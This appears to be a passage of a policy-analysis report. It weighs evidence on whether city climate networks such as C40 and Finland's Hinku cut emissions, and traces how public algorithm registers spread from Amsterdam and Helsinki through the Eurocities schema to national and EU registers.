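Timing may explain some of the disagreement, because a network probably has most influence over what its members adopt while an idea is still new. Kern, Eckersley and Haupt (2023), in *Diffusion and upscaling of municipal climate mitigation and adaptation strategies in Germany*, studied Germany's 104 largest cities and concluded that city networks were the main trigger for the spread of local work on cutting emissions in the 1990s. Over the whole period, they attributed the spread of climate strategies to a combination of cities copying one another and influence from higher levels of government. Hanover turned to ICLEI when there was hardly anyone else to learn from. The Dutch cities began separate climate policies only in 2007 or later, when they could learn from many other sources.

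### What the networks asked for

Policy counts also don't measure how demanding the policies are. Bansard and colleagues examined thirteen transnational climate networks with 7,677 member cities and regions between them, and concluded that such networks could not substitute for ambitious international agreements.

Membership was heavily concentrated in Europe and North America. Most African countries other than South Africa had few or no members, and China, India and Brazil, where emissions were growing fast, had relatively few. Just 45 cities and regions linked all thirteen networks, and none was in a developing country. If networks spread policies from member to member, they did so mainly among places that already had the most contact with one another.

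Only four of the thirteen networks set a numerical target for cutting emissions. Two of these, the Western Climate Initiative and a conference of New England governors and eastern Canadian premiers, consisted of states and provinces. The other two, the Climate Alliance and the Covenant of Mayors, were among the eight city networks. The networks without a numerical target asked for general commitments, such as showing climate leadership, or focused on sharing good practice.

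The networks' targets were hard to compare because they used different starting years, so Bansard and colleagues converted them to changes between 1990 and 2020. The Climate Alliance's target of 10% every five years was equivalent to a cut of 30.5%. The Western Climate Initiative's target, a 15% cut from the 2005 level, allowed a 2% increase. National governments' unconditional, absolute targets under the UN climate convention averaged a cut of 11.3%. Only the Climate Alliance and the Covenant of Mayors had higher targets.

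Those two were also the only networks with procedures for monitoring and public reporting, and both seemed to accept that their members were not reporting well enough. Two others had some procedures. The remaining nine had no reporting requirements, although C40, which Bansard and colleagues considered a borderline case, promoted common methods of measurement. Fewer than half of C40's members appeared to have set an emissions target, and those targets used nine different starting years and seven end years.

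These findings date from the mid-2010s, and C40 has since made action on 2030 targets a condition of membership. They also exclude ICLEI, because its work extends beyond climate policy. But they cover much of the period in which researchers measured the effects of membership. Members can comply easily when a network requires only general commitments, so high adoption rates mean little in those cases.

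A demanding standard can also fail after a city adopts it. Lot and colleagues give the example of São Paulo, which hosted C40's mayors' summit in 2011. International engagement helped produce the city's climate law but did little to help implement it. A study that counts adoptions would still record São Paulo as a success.

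## Whether membership in climate networks reduces emissions

Krause found that ICLEI membership led American cities to do somewhat more about greenhouse gases, but this doesn't show whether those cities emitted less. Emissions are a harder test of the second premise, because a plan that nobody carries out doesn't reduce them. Few researchers have applied this test to a transnational network. In the most thorough attempt, Lot and colleagues found no effect of C40 membership on carbon dioxide emissions. Researchers who studied a national network in Finland found a cut of about 3%. The two results conflict less than they seem, since Lot and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size, and their emissions data would have hidden the effects of much that a mayor can do.

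### Three estimates for C40

Lot and colleagues assembled yearly data from 2002 to 2018 on 795 cities in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Of these, 43 belonged to C40, including 40 that joined during the period. The average member emitted 32.72 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the average non-member 3.81 million, so comparing their emissions directly would have been meaningless. The researchers instead compared changes in emissions over time, using three versions of difference-in-differences.

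They began with a regression that has this form:

$$E_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \gamma_i t + \delta M_{it} + \beta x_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$E_{it}$ is the emissions of city $i$ in year $t$. $M_{it}$ is 1 from the year a city joins C40, and $\delta$ is the effect of membership. The term $\alpha_i$ removes permanent differences between cities, $\lambda_t$ removes anything that affected all of them in the same year, such as a recession, and $\gamma_i t$ lets each city follow its own linear trend. The controls $x_{it}$ include population, density, economic output, weather, the quality of national government and the powers of regional authorities, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder.

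This regression has a known weakness when cities join at different times, because it partly uses existing members as the comparison for later ones. If the network is still pushing down early members' emissions, the regression understates the effect of joining on later members. Two newer methods avoid this. The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator compares each year's joiners only with cities that have not joined yet. The imputation method of Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess fits a model to cities while they are outside C40, predicts what members would have emitted had they stayed out, and subtracts that from their actual emissions.

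| Method | Estimated effect of membership (million tonnes a year) | 95% interval | Interval as a share of 32.72 million tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression with city trends | +0.57 | −0.83 to +1.98 | −2.5% to +6.1% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | +1.06 | −1.30 to +3.33 | −4.0% to +10.2% |
| Imputation | −0.17 | −1.19 to +0.86 | −3.6% to +2.6% |

None of the estimates differs significantly from zero. Allowing for a delay of one, two or three years did not change the regression results, and neither did using emissions per person.

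The lower ends of the intervals show how large a cut the study could have missed. At the lower end of the Callaway–Sant'Anna interval, C40 could have reduced its members' emissions by 1.3 million tonnes a year each, or 4% of the average. Across 40 members that would be a substantial 52 million tonnes a year. But the intervals do exclude much larger cuts. Many C40 cities have pledged to reach net zero by 2050, which from a 2010 baseline means cutting 2.5 percentage points a year. If members had kept to that path after joining while emissions in similar cities stayed flat, the gap over the first five years would have averaged 7.5%. The imputation estimate covers the same five years, and the largest cut within its interval is 3.6%.

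The imputation estimate deserves the most weight of the three. The regression's city trends can absorb an effect that builds up slowly, as one would expect with new building codes or tram lines. The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate is worse, because it provides almost no evidence about what happened after the year of joining. Only the cities that joined in 2005 had enough data after joining, and the published chart of effects by year ends with the year of joining. Lot and colleagues limited the imputation to groups of joiners they could observe from three years before joining to five years after, which in these data means cities that joined between 2005 and 2013.

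All three estimates are in tonnes, so the largest emitters influence them heavily. Tokyo's urban area emitted as much as 194.74 million tonnes in a year. A 1% change there moves a simple average of 40 members by about 49,000 tonnes, roughly twice as much as if a city that emits 2 million tonnes halved its emissions. The result for emissions per person eases this concern, because dividing by population removes most of the imbalance.

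The data also end in 2018, before C40 introduced its present membership conditions, so nobody has yet tested those this way.

### The fall before joining

The clearest change in emissions came before cities joined. Using the Callaway–Sant'Anna method, Lot and colleagues found that emissions fell by 2.15 million tonnes (interval 0.78 to 3.25 million) in the year before joining, or 6.6% of the average member's emissions. The founding members were megacities, however, and probably emitted more than the average. A test rejected the assumption that emissions in member and non-member cities had followed parallel trends (p = 0.003).

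Lot and colleagues left open whether cities had cut emissions to qualify for C40. This seems unlikely, because the fall in emissions occurred in 2004, among cities that joined in 2005, and the network did not yet exist. Selection and chance are both better explanations, the latter because the fall covers a single year in a small number of very large cities. The fall persisted when the researchers matched each member with a similar non-member, but when they used the imputation method, they found no sign that members and non-members had diverged before the members joined.

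### What the emissions data can register

Lot and colleagues took their independent emissions estimates from ODIAC, a worldwide map of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. *CO2 emissions from C40 cities* (Ahn, Goldberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the map is made. ODIAC's makers start with each country's total, which comes from national energy statistics. They place power plant emissions at the plants' locations, using a global database, and spread the rest over a grid of one-kilometre squares according to how brightly each square shines at night.

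Suppose a city produces 5% of its country's night-time light, and it replaces enough gas boilers to cut emissions by a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. ODIAC distributes the fall in the national total by brightness, so it records a fall of only 50,000 tonnes in the city and 950,000 tonnes elsewhere in the country, including in places in the comparison group. Even a very successful policy on boilers, buses or insulation would therefore barely show up as a difference between members and non-members.

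ODIAC can register the opening or closing of a power plant only if the plant database is up to date, and work on that database stopped in 2012. The Michoud power plant in New Orleans produced a third of the city's fossil carbon dioxide in 2014 and closed in 2016. Emissions fell by 13.1% a year between 2014 and 2017 according to the city's own inventory, but by only 1.6% a year in ODIAC, because ODIAC still included the plant.

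Lot and colleagues defend ODIAC by pointing out that it correlates strongly with other emissions figures, including a dataset covering 343 cities. But that correlation is between levels of emissions, and a map can correctly show that Tokyo emits more than a small town while being wrong about whether Tokyo's emissions are rising. Ahn and colleagues found this pattern when they compared ODIAC with C40 members' own inventories. Levels agreed fairly well across 78 cities ($R^2$ = 0.72), but for the 39 cities with inventories for two different years, the two sources agreed on the direction of change in only 24, not much better than chance. The differences between their annual rates of change had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, or 1.2 points in Europe. Ahn and colleagues concluded that ODIAC was unsuitable for tracking a city's progress. One of them worked for C40, which has an interest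 in defending its members' own figures, but the closure of the New Orleans plant does not depend on those figures.

Random errors of this kind matter less in an average over many cities. With 39 cities, a standard deviation of 3.9 points leaves an uncertainty of about 0.6 points in the average rate. Spreading local cuts across a whole country is a more serious problem, because it pushes the measured effect of local policy towards zero however many cities are included. The intervals in the table don't reflect this bias, so the true effect of C40 could lie outside them, especially if it came through buildings and transport.

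The areas measured also do not match the member cities' boundaries well. Lot and colleagues measured emissions for functional urban areas, which include a city's commuter belt. Sydney's C40 member is the City of Sydney, which has about 250,000 of the metropolis's 5.2 million residents. Even if it eliminated all emissions within its limits, the urban area's total would hardly change.

City inventories have their own gaps. Amman's inventory listed no power generation in the city, although two gas-fired plants stand inside the boundary it used. Satellites may eventually provide a better check. *Satellite-based Analysis of CO2 Emissions in Global Cities*, by Ahn, Goldberg and colleagues, used measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over 54 C40 cities to estimate their combined emissions. The result was within 7% of the totals from ODIAC and a similar dataset. The measurements began in 2019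 and provide only one estimate per city, so they can't yet show whether a city's emissions changed after it joined the network.

### Copenhagen and Bogotá

Lot and colleagues paired the statistics with case studies of Copenhagen and Bogotá, which they picked partly because emissions had fallen in one and risen in the other. The case studies drew on city plans, outside reports and at least two interviews for each city.

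Copenhagen made large cuts in emissions between 2005 and 2015 under its own climate plans, and nothing in the case linked those cuts to C40. The city's departments had learned to work together before it joined the network, and it had the money, staff and monitoring to run its programme. Membership motivated staff, and the publicity helped the city press for changes in national law. About half of its planned projects had reached implementation. The city had also counted on a congestion zone and changes to energy taxes, but neither was adopted at the national level.

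C40 gave Bogotá dedicated staff and access to consultants, and its involvement was crucial in getting departments to cooperate. Yet the city had carried out none of its planned projects, and half were still at the scoping stage.

Bogotá had hardly had time to act on its plan, which dates from 2021, so this result is less damning for C40 than it sounds. The research appears to have been done within months of the plan's publication. The case study mentions that Copenhagen's mayor took office in October 2020, and *Transnational Municipal Networks not a panacea* (Lot, 2021), a master's thesis finished in August 2021, already compares the same two cities. A visit so soon after a city publishes a 30-year plan will find mostly scoping work. The case is better evidence of what C40 supplied, which was considerable, than of what resulted from it.

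### A Finnish network with better data

The Finnish Environment Institute, a state research body, coordinates Finland's Hinku network, which is national rather than transnational. Hinku is still a useful comparison because the institute calculates emissions for every Finnish municipality, using the same method and detailed local data. This avoids self-reporting and the worst of the problem with ODIAC.

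Hinku also requires more of its members than most climate networks did. A municipal council must vote to join and accept a target of cutting emissions 80% from 2007 levels by 2030. The municipality then appoints a contact person, forms a working group, writes an annual climate plan and reports on progress.

Karhinen, Peltomaa and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of a climate network*, analysed municipal emissions from 2005 to 2017, including those of 37 network members. They estimated that membership lowered emissions by 3.1%, give or take 2.3 percentage points. Emissions did not drop in the one or two years before a municipality joined. The effect was significant for electric heating and waste treatment, but not for road traffic. In interviews covering 40 member municipalities, 60% mentioned concrete measures that joining had influenced, such as energy renovations or solar panels. Staff also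 cited the council's vote when they asked for money, much as staff in Offenbach did.

A 3.1% cut for the average C40 city would be about a million tonnes a year. The intervals from the imputation and Callaway–Sant'Anna methods include an effect of that size, while the interval from the regression with city trends narrowly excludes it. So C40 could have been as effective as Hinku, and Lot and colleagues might well have missed the effect.

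The Finnish estimate may be too high, though. Karhinen and colleagues describe their model as two-way, which normally means it has a term for each municipality and another for each year. The equation they print has no year term, and the degrees of freedom they report fit a model without one. Emissions fell in 292 of Finland's 310 municipalities over the period, partly because electricity from the national grid became cleaner. Municipalities could join only from 2008, so the membership years come late in the period, when emissions were lower nearly everywhere. Without year terms, the estimated effect of membership can include some of that general decline.

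The estimates are consistent with this. When the model controlled for little more than the weather, members appeared to emit about 12% less. Adding population, income and education reduced the figure to 4.5%, and adding politics, fuel prices and the local economy reduced it to 3.1%. The model had removed permanent differences between municipalities from the start, so they cannot explain why the estimate shrank. The added variables were probably picking up the national trend, and may not have captured all of it.

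The Finnish Environment Institute's *Seeking the effectiveness of Hinku status* provides some support for a real effect. It compares the emissions of members and non-members of the Hinku network year by year. The two groups followed similar paths until 2012, and then members' emissions fell further. But some of those members joined long after 2012, which looks more like selection than an effect of joining. The institute acknowledges that the municipalities that joined may already have been climate-conscious. It also notes that non-members can use most of the network's lessons, which would make the measured effect too small. The institute has a stake in the answer, since it runs the network and employed all four researchers.

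### Power plants and larger samples of cities

In *Can transnational municipal networks mitigate the carbon pollution*, Grant, Leffel and Johnson (2023) used data on individual power plants around the world. After accounting for the plants' characteristics and national policies, they found that plants in cities that belonged to climate networks emitted less carbon dioxide than plants in other cities. The difference was greatest in less developed countries, but membership had little bearing on emissions from the world's worst polluters.

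Data on individual plants avoid the need to estimate local emissions by spreading national totals over a map. The finding for poorer countries also fits what Lot and colleagues heard in Bogotá, and suggests that an OECD sample leaves out many of the places where a network could matter most. But it is harder to see how membership would lower a plant's emissions, since few mayors can tell a power company what to burn. Strong public pressure for clean air may lead a city both to push out dirty plants and to join a climate network, in which case plants in member cities would look cleaner even if the network had no effect. And if the largest polluters hardly respond, total emissions fall by less than the effect on a typical plant would suggest.

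Leffel (2020), in *Urban Political Ecology of Global Urban Climate Change Mitigation*, examined changes in emissions in 330 cities across 49 countries between 2005 and 2013. Cities that belonged to more environmental networks made larger reductions. So did cities with a greater concentration of environmental consultancies and those in countries with stricter climate regulation. Leffel's case studies suggest that advice can produce results through energy performance contracts, in which a contractor upgrades a building's equipment and guarantees savings on its energy bills.

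This makes Leffel's account more than a bare correlation. Still, a city with money and a serious interest in climate policy is likely to join several networks and to attract consultants, so neither the networks nor the consultants need be the cause of its emissions cuts. The two studies' findings also differ on national governments. Leffel found that strict national regulation went with larger cuts in cities, whereas Grant and colleagues, Leffel among them, found no relation between national climate policies and power plants' performance over time.

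*Testing the efficacy of voluntary urban greenhouse gas emissions inventories* (Khan and Sovacool, 2016) came closer to testing whether adoption leads to results. It analysed 25 of the more than 500 cities that voluntarily report their climate commitments to a registry, according to Lot and colleagues. Cities with more ambitious goals or with long-term goals did not cut emissions faster. Cities did better if their country had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

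With 25 cities, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the analysis could have missed a moderate benefit from ambitious goals. Because the sample contains only cities that report, it also can't show what they gained by reporting. The Kyoto result is more interesting because it suggests that binding national commitments helped, while voluntary local ones seemed to make no difference. But countries with Kyoto targets were mostly rich and already losing heavy industry, which would have lowered their cities' emissions even without the treaty.

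### What cities count and what C40 claims

Lot and colleagues cite *Three-scope carbon emission inventories of global cities* (Wiedmann, Chen and colleagues, 2021) for the concern that C40 cities under-report their emissions. The paper is about emissions that cities leave out, rather than false figures. An inventory can include emissions from sources inside the city (Scope 1), emissions from the grid energy it uses (Scope 2), and emissions elsewhere that its consumption causes, such as from making imported steel or food (Scope 3). Wiedmann and colleagues calculated that 79 C40 cities would miss 4% of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions if they counted only emissions from their own territory. If they counted only emissions from their consumption, they would miss 41% of their territorial emissions.

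So a city can follow the rules and still report a fall in emissions because a factory moved away. *The POETICs of industrial carbon dioxide emissions in Japan*, an early study of Japanese cities, found a significant effect of ICLEI membership on industrial emissions but cautioned that dirty manufacturing can relocate. Leaving out emissions outside the city can also make the networks look less effective. Copenhagen's kitchens cut emissions mostly on farms outside the city, and ODIAC would record almost none of that reduction. ODIAC also leaves out methane, so it misses much of the benefit of better waste treatment, one of the areas where Hinku seemed to have an effect.

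C40 itself makes a stronger claim for cities. In the headline of *Cities aren't waiting to act*, from August 2026, it describes them as "outpacing their own governments on transitioning away from fossil fuels". Even if that is true of every member, a comparison with national governments can't show what the network contributed. A country's emissions include those from farms, refineries and steelworks, which most big cities lack or lost decades ago. A large city with good public transport could easily move faster than its country without joining a network. To test the network's contribution, C40 would have to compare its members with similar cities that never joined.

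Members' own inventories are more mixed than the headline. Ahn and colleagues found that, among 46 C40 cities that had published figures for more than one year, emissions had fallen in 25, at a median rate of 2.0% a year, and risen in 21, at a median rate of 1.5%. These figures have no comparison group either, so neither the reductions nor the increases can be attributed to C40 membership. A fast-growing member might have emitted even more outside the network.

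### What a null average leaves open

An average effect near zero is compatible with large effects in some cities. Suppose C40 caused ten average-sized members to cut their emissions by 10% and did nothing for the other thirty. The average effect would be 2.5%, or 0.82 million tonnes, which lies just inside all three intervals. Membership could also have helped some cities and distracted others with summits and paperwork. Lot and colleagues treated membership as a yes or no, so a city that hosts a C40 office counts the same as one that rarely responds to the network.

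A particular city can't assume from this that it was among the ten. In Copenhagen, the interviews did not uncover a measure that the city would have skipped without C40. To make the case for a single city, researchers would need to identify such a measure and use local records, such as fuel bills or building surveys, to estimate how much it cut emissions.

The null result is weaker evidence on the second premise than it first appears, because ODIAC would have missed many changes in practice even if C40 had caused them. But people who argue that networks cut emissions need positive evidence, and their best is a modest, possibly inflated estimate for a national network backed by a state institute.

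## How algorithm registers spread from Amsterdam and Helsinki

City networks have worked on AI for a much shorter time than on climate, so few AI standards can be traced from invention to use. One is the algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms a government uses, with a description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first two in September 2020, and in January 2023 the city network Eurocities released a common template developed from them.

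Registers have since spread widely, but there is little evidence that the Eurocities template has spread with them. The three Dutch cities involved in the template now publish in a national register with its own template. Registering an algorithm seems to make officials think harder about it, but the published entry is much less useful to outsiders.

### The first eight entries

Amsterdam and Helsinki developed their registers with Saidot, a Finnish company that sells software for governing AI. *Algorithmic Governance in Local Governments*, a master's thesis on Amsterdam (Lavín Barrientos, 2024), traces the collaboration to 2019, when the two cities found they shared an interest in being open about AI. Neither city had a finished product in mind, and Saidot supplied the platform and a structured way to describe each algorithm's purpose, data, logic and possible effects on residents.

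The registers started very small. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, counted eight entries: five in Helsinki, mostly chatbots, and three in Amsterdam. Amsterdam's entries were camera cars that check parked vehicles, a program that sends complaints about public spaces to the right department, and a model that estimates the likelihood that someone is illegally letting a home to tourists.

Cath and Jansen objected mainly to what the cities had left out. Neither register covered welfare or law enforcement, the areas where algorithms had caused the worst scandals in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax office, relying on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam's register also covered only the city's own systems. It listed a crowd-monitoring experiment, for example, but not the facial recognition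 trials that police were running in the same places.

Amsterdam also removed two entries from the register's main page during 2021, including the one for the crowd monitor, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why. By mid-2024 the monitor was listed again, marked as retired.

### From two registers to a shared schema

Barcelona, Bologna, Brussels, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia then worked through Eurocities to develop a data schema that other cities could copy. The nine cities in the title of Eurocities' *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) are these seven plus Amsterdam and Helsinki, whose registers served as the models. The schema is a fixed list of fields, with a name, type and description for each. If every city fills in the same fields, residents and researchers can compare algorithms across cities.

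According to Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023), a set of workshop slides, the cities first agreed on the purpose of a register. They then worked out which functions it needed and what information those functions required, and wrote the schema last. The schema has six groups of fields. The sample entry below, for Amsterdam's parking cars, is an illustration compiled from published descriptions, not the city's own entry.

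| Group | Main fields | Sample entry: Amsterdam's parking cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic information | Name, short description, responsible organisation, department, contact e-mail | Automated parking control. Cars with cameras check the number plates of parked vehicles. City of Amsterdam. |
| Use case | Decision-making process, goals, impact, risks, risk category | Enforces parking rules across 150,000 street spaces, to keep the city accessible. A driver could receive a wrongful fine. |
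| Data | Source data, training data, data bias, data protection impact assessment | Source data: camera images and number plates. Training data: the supplier would have to disclose this. |
| Algorithm | Type of algorithm, methods and models, considered alternatives | Object detection, in software that an outside supplier controls. One alternative is wardens on foot. |
| Oversight | Performance monitoring, human intervention, objection procedure | The city would state how often fines prove wrong, whether a person checks the images, and how a driver can object. |
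| Metadata | Information about the entry itself | For example, the date of the last update. |

*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) examines which fields the register schema requires a city to complete. These include source data, training data, performance monitoring, human intervention, objection procedure and type of use (descriptive, diagnostic, predictive or prescriptive). The field on bias in the data is optional. The requirements have little force, because cities use the schema voluntarily and nobody enforces it. The fields also take free text, so a city could complete the training data field with a single vague sentence.

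A former head of digital rights in Amsterdam told Lavín Barrientos that the city finds it hard to explain the criteria used by the parking cars because the supplier controls the software and its decision-making. Amsterdam also wrote transparency clauses for its contracts, partly because a city can't disclose information that its supplier withholds.

### Who uses the schema

Eurocities interviewed officials from Barcelona, Brussels, Helsinki and Rotterdam around the time of the launch, and reported that all the cities involved would soon start publishing registers. This was optimistic, since Brussels had not begun to build one and even Helsinki was unsure that its list was complete. Pasi Rautio, a manager in Helsinki's strategy department, pointed out that the city employed almost 40,000 people and had many projects under way.

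There seems to be no public list of cities that run a register on the schema today. The available evidence on the nine is patchy:

| City | Part in the schema | Evidence of a register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam | Model | Own register since 2020, with four entries in mid-2024; 69 entries in the Dutch national register in June 2026 |
| Helsinki | Model | Own register since 2020 |
| Rotterdam | Developer | 28 entries in the Dutch national register in June 2026 |
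| Eindhoven | Developer | 6 entries in the Dutch national register in June 2026 |
| Barcelona | Developer | Announcement in January 2023 that the model would operate that year |
| Brussels | Developer | Still preparing to commission a register in 2023 |
| Bologna, Mannheim, Sofia | Developers | Eurocities' statement that registers would soon follow |

None of this shows that any city has put the schema into use. The Ajuntament de Barcelona announced the city's plan in *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023), published on the day of the launch. Lavín Barrientos names seven cities that "use the standard", but they are the same seven, including Brussels, that CIDOB's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard* lists as collaborators on it. It is even harder to tell whether cities outside the original nine have adopted the schema, although the Cities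 Coalition for Digital Rights has also promoted it.

The schema doesn't appear to have developed much either. Eurocities' slides from March 2023 link to version 0.3.1, and Peljto and colleagues were still analysing that version in 2026. A version number below 1 usually marks a draft. If many cities were using the schema, they would probably have found something to change, although a standard can also stay the same because it works well.

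The Dutch national register has grown much faster. It opened in December 2022, a month before Eurocities released its schema, and has its own publication standard, which had reached version 1.0.10 by November 2024 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard*, 2024). The standard has one free-text field for data and does not separate training data from the data an algorithm processes in use. Rotterdam and Eindhoven therefore publish on a national template that requires less information about training data than the Eurocities schema they helped to write.

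### Copying and coincidence

The link between the first registers and the Eurocities schema is well documented. A 2020 white paper by Saidot, Amsterdam and Helsinki, quoted by Lavín Barrientos, calls a register a "standardised, searchable and archivable way to document the decisions and assumptions" behind an algorithm, from its development until its makers are "ultimately dismantling" it. Eurocities' slides repeat this definition almost word for word, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Eurocities also made its project website from a copy of an earlier Dutch one on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

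Amsterdam may also have influenced national policy. A former data protection officer for the city told Lavín Barrientos that officials had used its example as a guide at the national level. This is one insider's account, and Amsterdam could have influenced its own national government without a city network.

The same register design spread to Scotland commercially. Peljto and colleagues report that Scotland's register runs on the platform that Amsterdam and Helsinki used. Lavín Barrientos describes the company Saidot's work with the two cities as the start of a business it could take to others. A company selling a product has more reason to keep looking for customers than a network secretariat that has finished a project.

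Other registers resemble the first two but may not derive from them. Nantes, Antibes and Lyon published registers after Amsterdam and Helsinki, but a 2016 French law already dealt with algorithmic transparency. Britain launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for all central government departments in 2024. The Eurocities schema came out too late to have inspired the British standard. The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers could have inspired it, but shared fields would not prove this, since almost any register would list an algorithm's name, purpose and owner.

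Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, looked for signs of influence on a larger scale. They gathered 8,368 records from national registers and international inventories, which together covered 72 countries. For each register, they noted which of 23 kinds of information it had a field for. They then measured the similarity of each pair with the Jaccard index:

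$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is the number of fields that both registers have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one register has ten fields, another has twelve and they share eight, the index is 8/14, or 0.57. An index of 1 means the two registers have exactly the same fields. The average across all 120 pairs was 0.53.

If governments had copied whatever was current when they built their registers, registers launched around the same time should be more alike. Pairs launched within two years of each other had an average similarity score of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for pairs launched further apart. To test whether chance could explain this gap, Das and Guha repeatedly shuffled the launch dates among the registers. A gap at least as large appeared about 18% of the time (p = 0.184), so the difference was not statistically significant.

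This doesn't count against Eurocities, because Das and Guha excluded single-city registers, the kind the Eurocities schema is for. The test is also likely to miss some kinds of copying. If every government had copied Amsterdam's template, early and late registers would look alike, and the gap between the two groups would be zero. Reducing each schema to 23 yes-or-no answers also removes its wording, where the copying in the Eurocities slides is easiest to see.

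Das and Guha's data are more useful for showing which fields have spread. Fields that would help a resident challenge a decision have spread much less than those that identify the system. Every register had fields for an algorithm's name and the organisation responsible, but fields for risks, the legal basis and outside evaluation each appeared in only two. Das and Guha found a field for appeals in just one, the US federal inventory, though they may have missed another, since Britain's *Algorithmic transparency data standard* also lists one. By their count, the Dutch national register has no such field, even though the Eurocities schema requires an entry on how to object.

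### What the registers contain now

In 2020, the philosopher Luciano Floridi published an early case for algorithm registers, less than a month after Amsterdam and Helsinki announced theirs. He saw AI as a new public utility, a practical way to run increasingly complex cities, and thought registers would help people accept it as one. He argued that cities could easily add systems to a register and that other cities could copy it. He also thought registers would create a culture in which people who use AI services can monitor those services and so determine how they behave.

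Cath and Jansen replied that registers risked becoming "ethics theater", a show of good conduct that makes AI look harmless while the most dangerous systems stay off the list. They expected these omissions to continue because governments have strong political reasons to keep sensitive systems hidden. They also thought Floridi had skipped the question of whether a city should use AI for a given task at all.

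The best data on this dispute come from the national Dutch Algorithm Register, whose *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Floridi was right that governments can add entries easily. Amsterdam went from three entries in 2021 to 69, although the increase was in the national register. The city's own register still listed only four in mid-2024, none of them for welfare, even though its algorithm team told Lavín Barrientos that it prioritized high-risk systems such as those used for welfare benefits.

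Government bodies have labelled 41 of the register's entries as high-risk AI and another 653 as "impactful" algorithms, so it is no longer limited to harmless systems, as Cath and Jansen had feared it would be. These figures don't show how many sensitive systems are missing, but the register appears far from complete. By June 2026, about 147 of the country's 342 municipalities had published nothing. A small town may have little to report, but Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht had also published nothing. The government had wanted every algorithm relevant to citizens in the register by 2025.

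Coverage of the Dutch algorithm register has improved. Nieuwenhuizen (2024), as summarised by Peljto and colleagues, found that more than half of municipalities had registered no algorithms. By June 2026, that share had fallen to 43%.

In another check on completeness, Das and Guha compared the Dutch register with Public Sector Tech Watch, a separate inventory that covers many European countries and has 168 Dutch records. Only nine of these matched any of the 1,507 entries in the national register. They probably missed some matches, because the two sources may use different names for the same system. The inventory also contains many pilot projects, whereas most Dutch entries describe systems in operation. Even so, nine is very few for two lists that are supposed to cover the same government.

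A long list also isn't much use if the entries contain little information. Nieuwenhuizen found that only 5% of entries included an assessment of the algorithm's effect on fundamental rights. Regulators and campaign groups, who have the skills and motive to examine the entries, said they found the information of limited use. This is the strongest evidence against Floridi's hope that people would watch AI services and so control them, because ordinary residents are unlikely to get more from an entry than professional watchdogs do. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that governments should write for these intermediaries if they want registers to support outside scrutiny.

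The entries may have improved since then, but results from other countries suggest that adding fields is not enough. The US federal inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, the most of any that Das and Guha compared, but its records are only 55% complete on average. Britain's records were almost complete, though there were just 133.

### Germany's voluntary platforms

Peljto and colleagues found the same problem in Germany, which has no national register. They turned the goals of a detailed proposal for one into checklists and applied these to two existing platforms. The federal government describes the first, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), as its AI transparency register. The second, Plattform Lernende Systeme, mainly promotes AI research and business.

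The marketplace has a field for data protection impact assessments, but it was empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no public explanation. The marketplace gives a risk classification for each system without further detail, while Plattform Lernende Systeme publishes no information about risk. Both are voluntary, and neither gives residents much opportunity to comment on an entry or report a problem. The researchers judged that the marketplace mainly helps public bodies learn about one another's systems.

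Peljto and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their audit. They could see only public information, and their checklist gives a missing logo the same weight as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. Neither limit affects the finding about the empty fields.

The Eurocities network's work has had no visible influence on either German platform, even though Mannheim helped to write the network's schema, which was available two years before the marketplace opened in January 2025. The schema has a required field for training data, but Peljto and colleagues found that neither platform generally publishes such information. They also consider the proposal for a national register less detailed on training data than the Eurocities schema.

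### The EU database

The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk AI systems, which was not yet available when Peljto and colleagues did their audit. Disclosure in city registers is voluntary. The EU database will make it mandatory, but for a much smaller set of systems. If the Dutch labels are a guide, high-risk AI makes up less than 3% of the algorithms that governments now register.

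The law's definition of AI narrows the database further. The European Commission's guidelines give linear and logistic regression, two common statistical methods, as examples of techniques the definition excludes. A simple scoring formula could therefore affect someone's benefits without appearing in the database. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public. Cath and Jansen criticised the first city registers for leaving out law enforcement, and the EU's public list omits it too.

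City registers can therefore still supplement EU law, because a city is free to list systems that the law does not cover, but only if it chooses to. Paula Boet Serrano, who managed digital rights projects for Barcelona, told Eurocities that cities' efforts were entirely voluntary and that a legal duty on all public bodies might be the next logical step.

### What registration changes inside government

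The best argument that registers are not just for show is their effect on officials. Nieuwenhuizen found that registration disciplined officials, who had to consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks in order to complete an entry. Nieuwenhuizen called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Peljto and colleagues cite similar findings from case studies of six Dutch public organisations, and conclude that registers work better for managing algorithms internally than for public accountability.

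At first, Amsterdam's algorithm team had to chase departments for information. Many officials did not realise that they used algorithms, and others resisted because registration meant extra work or because the national scandals had made them nervous. Over time, the team told Lavín Barrientos, many officials responsible for a system began to ask for guidance themselves. The team said the new national register had helped to convince colleagues, so the change was not due to the city's voluntary effort alone.

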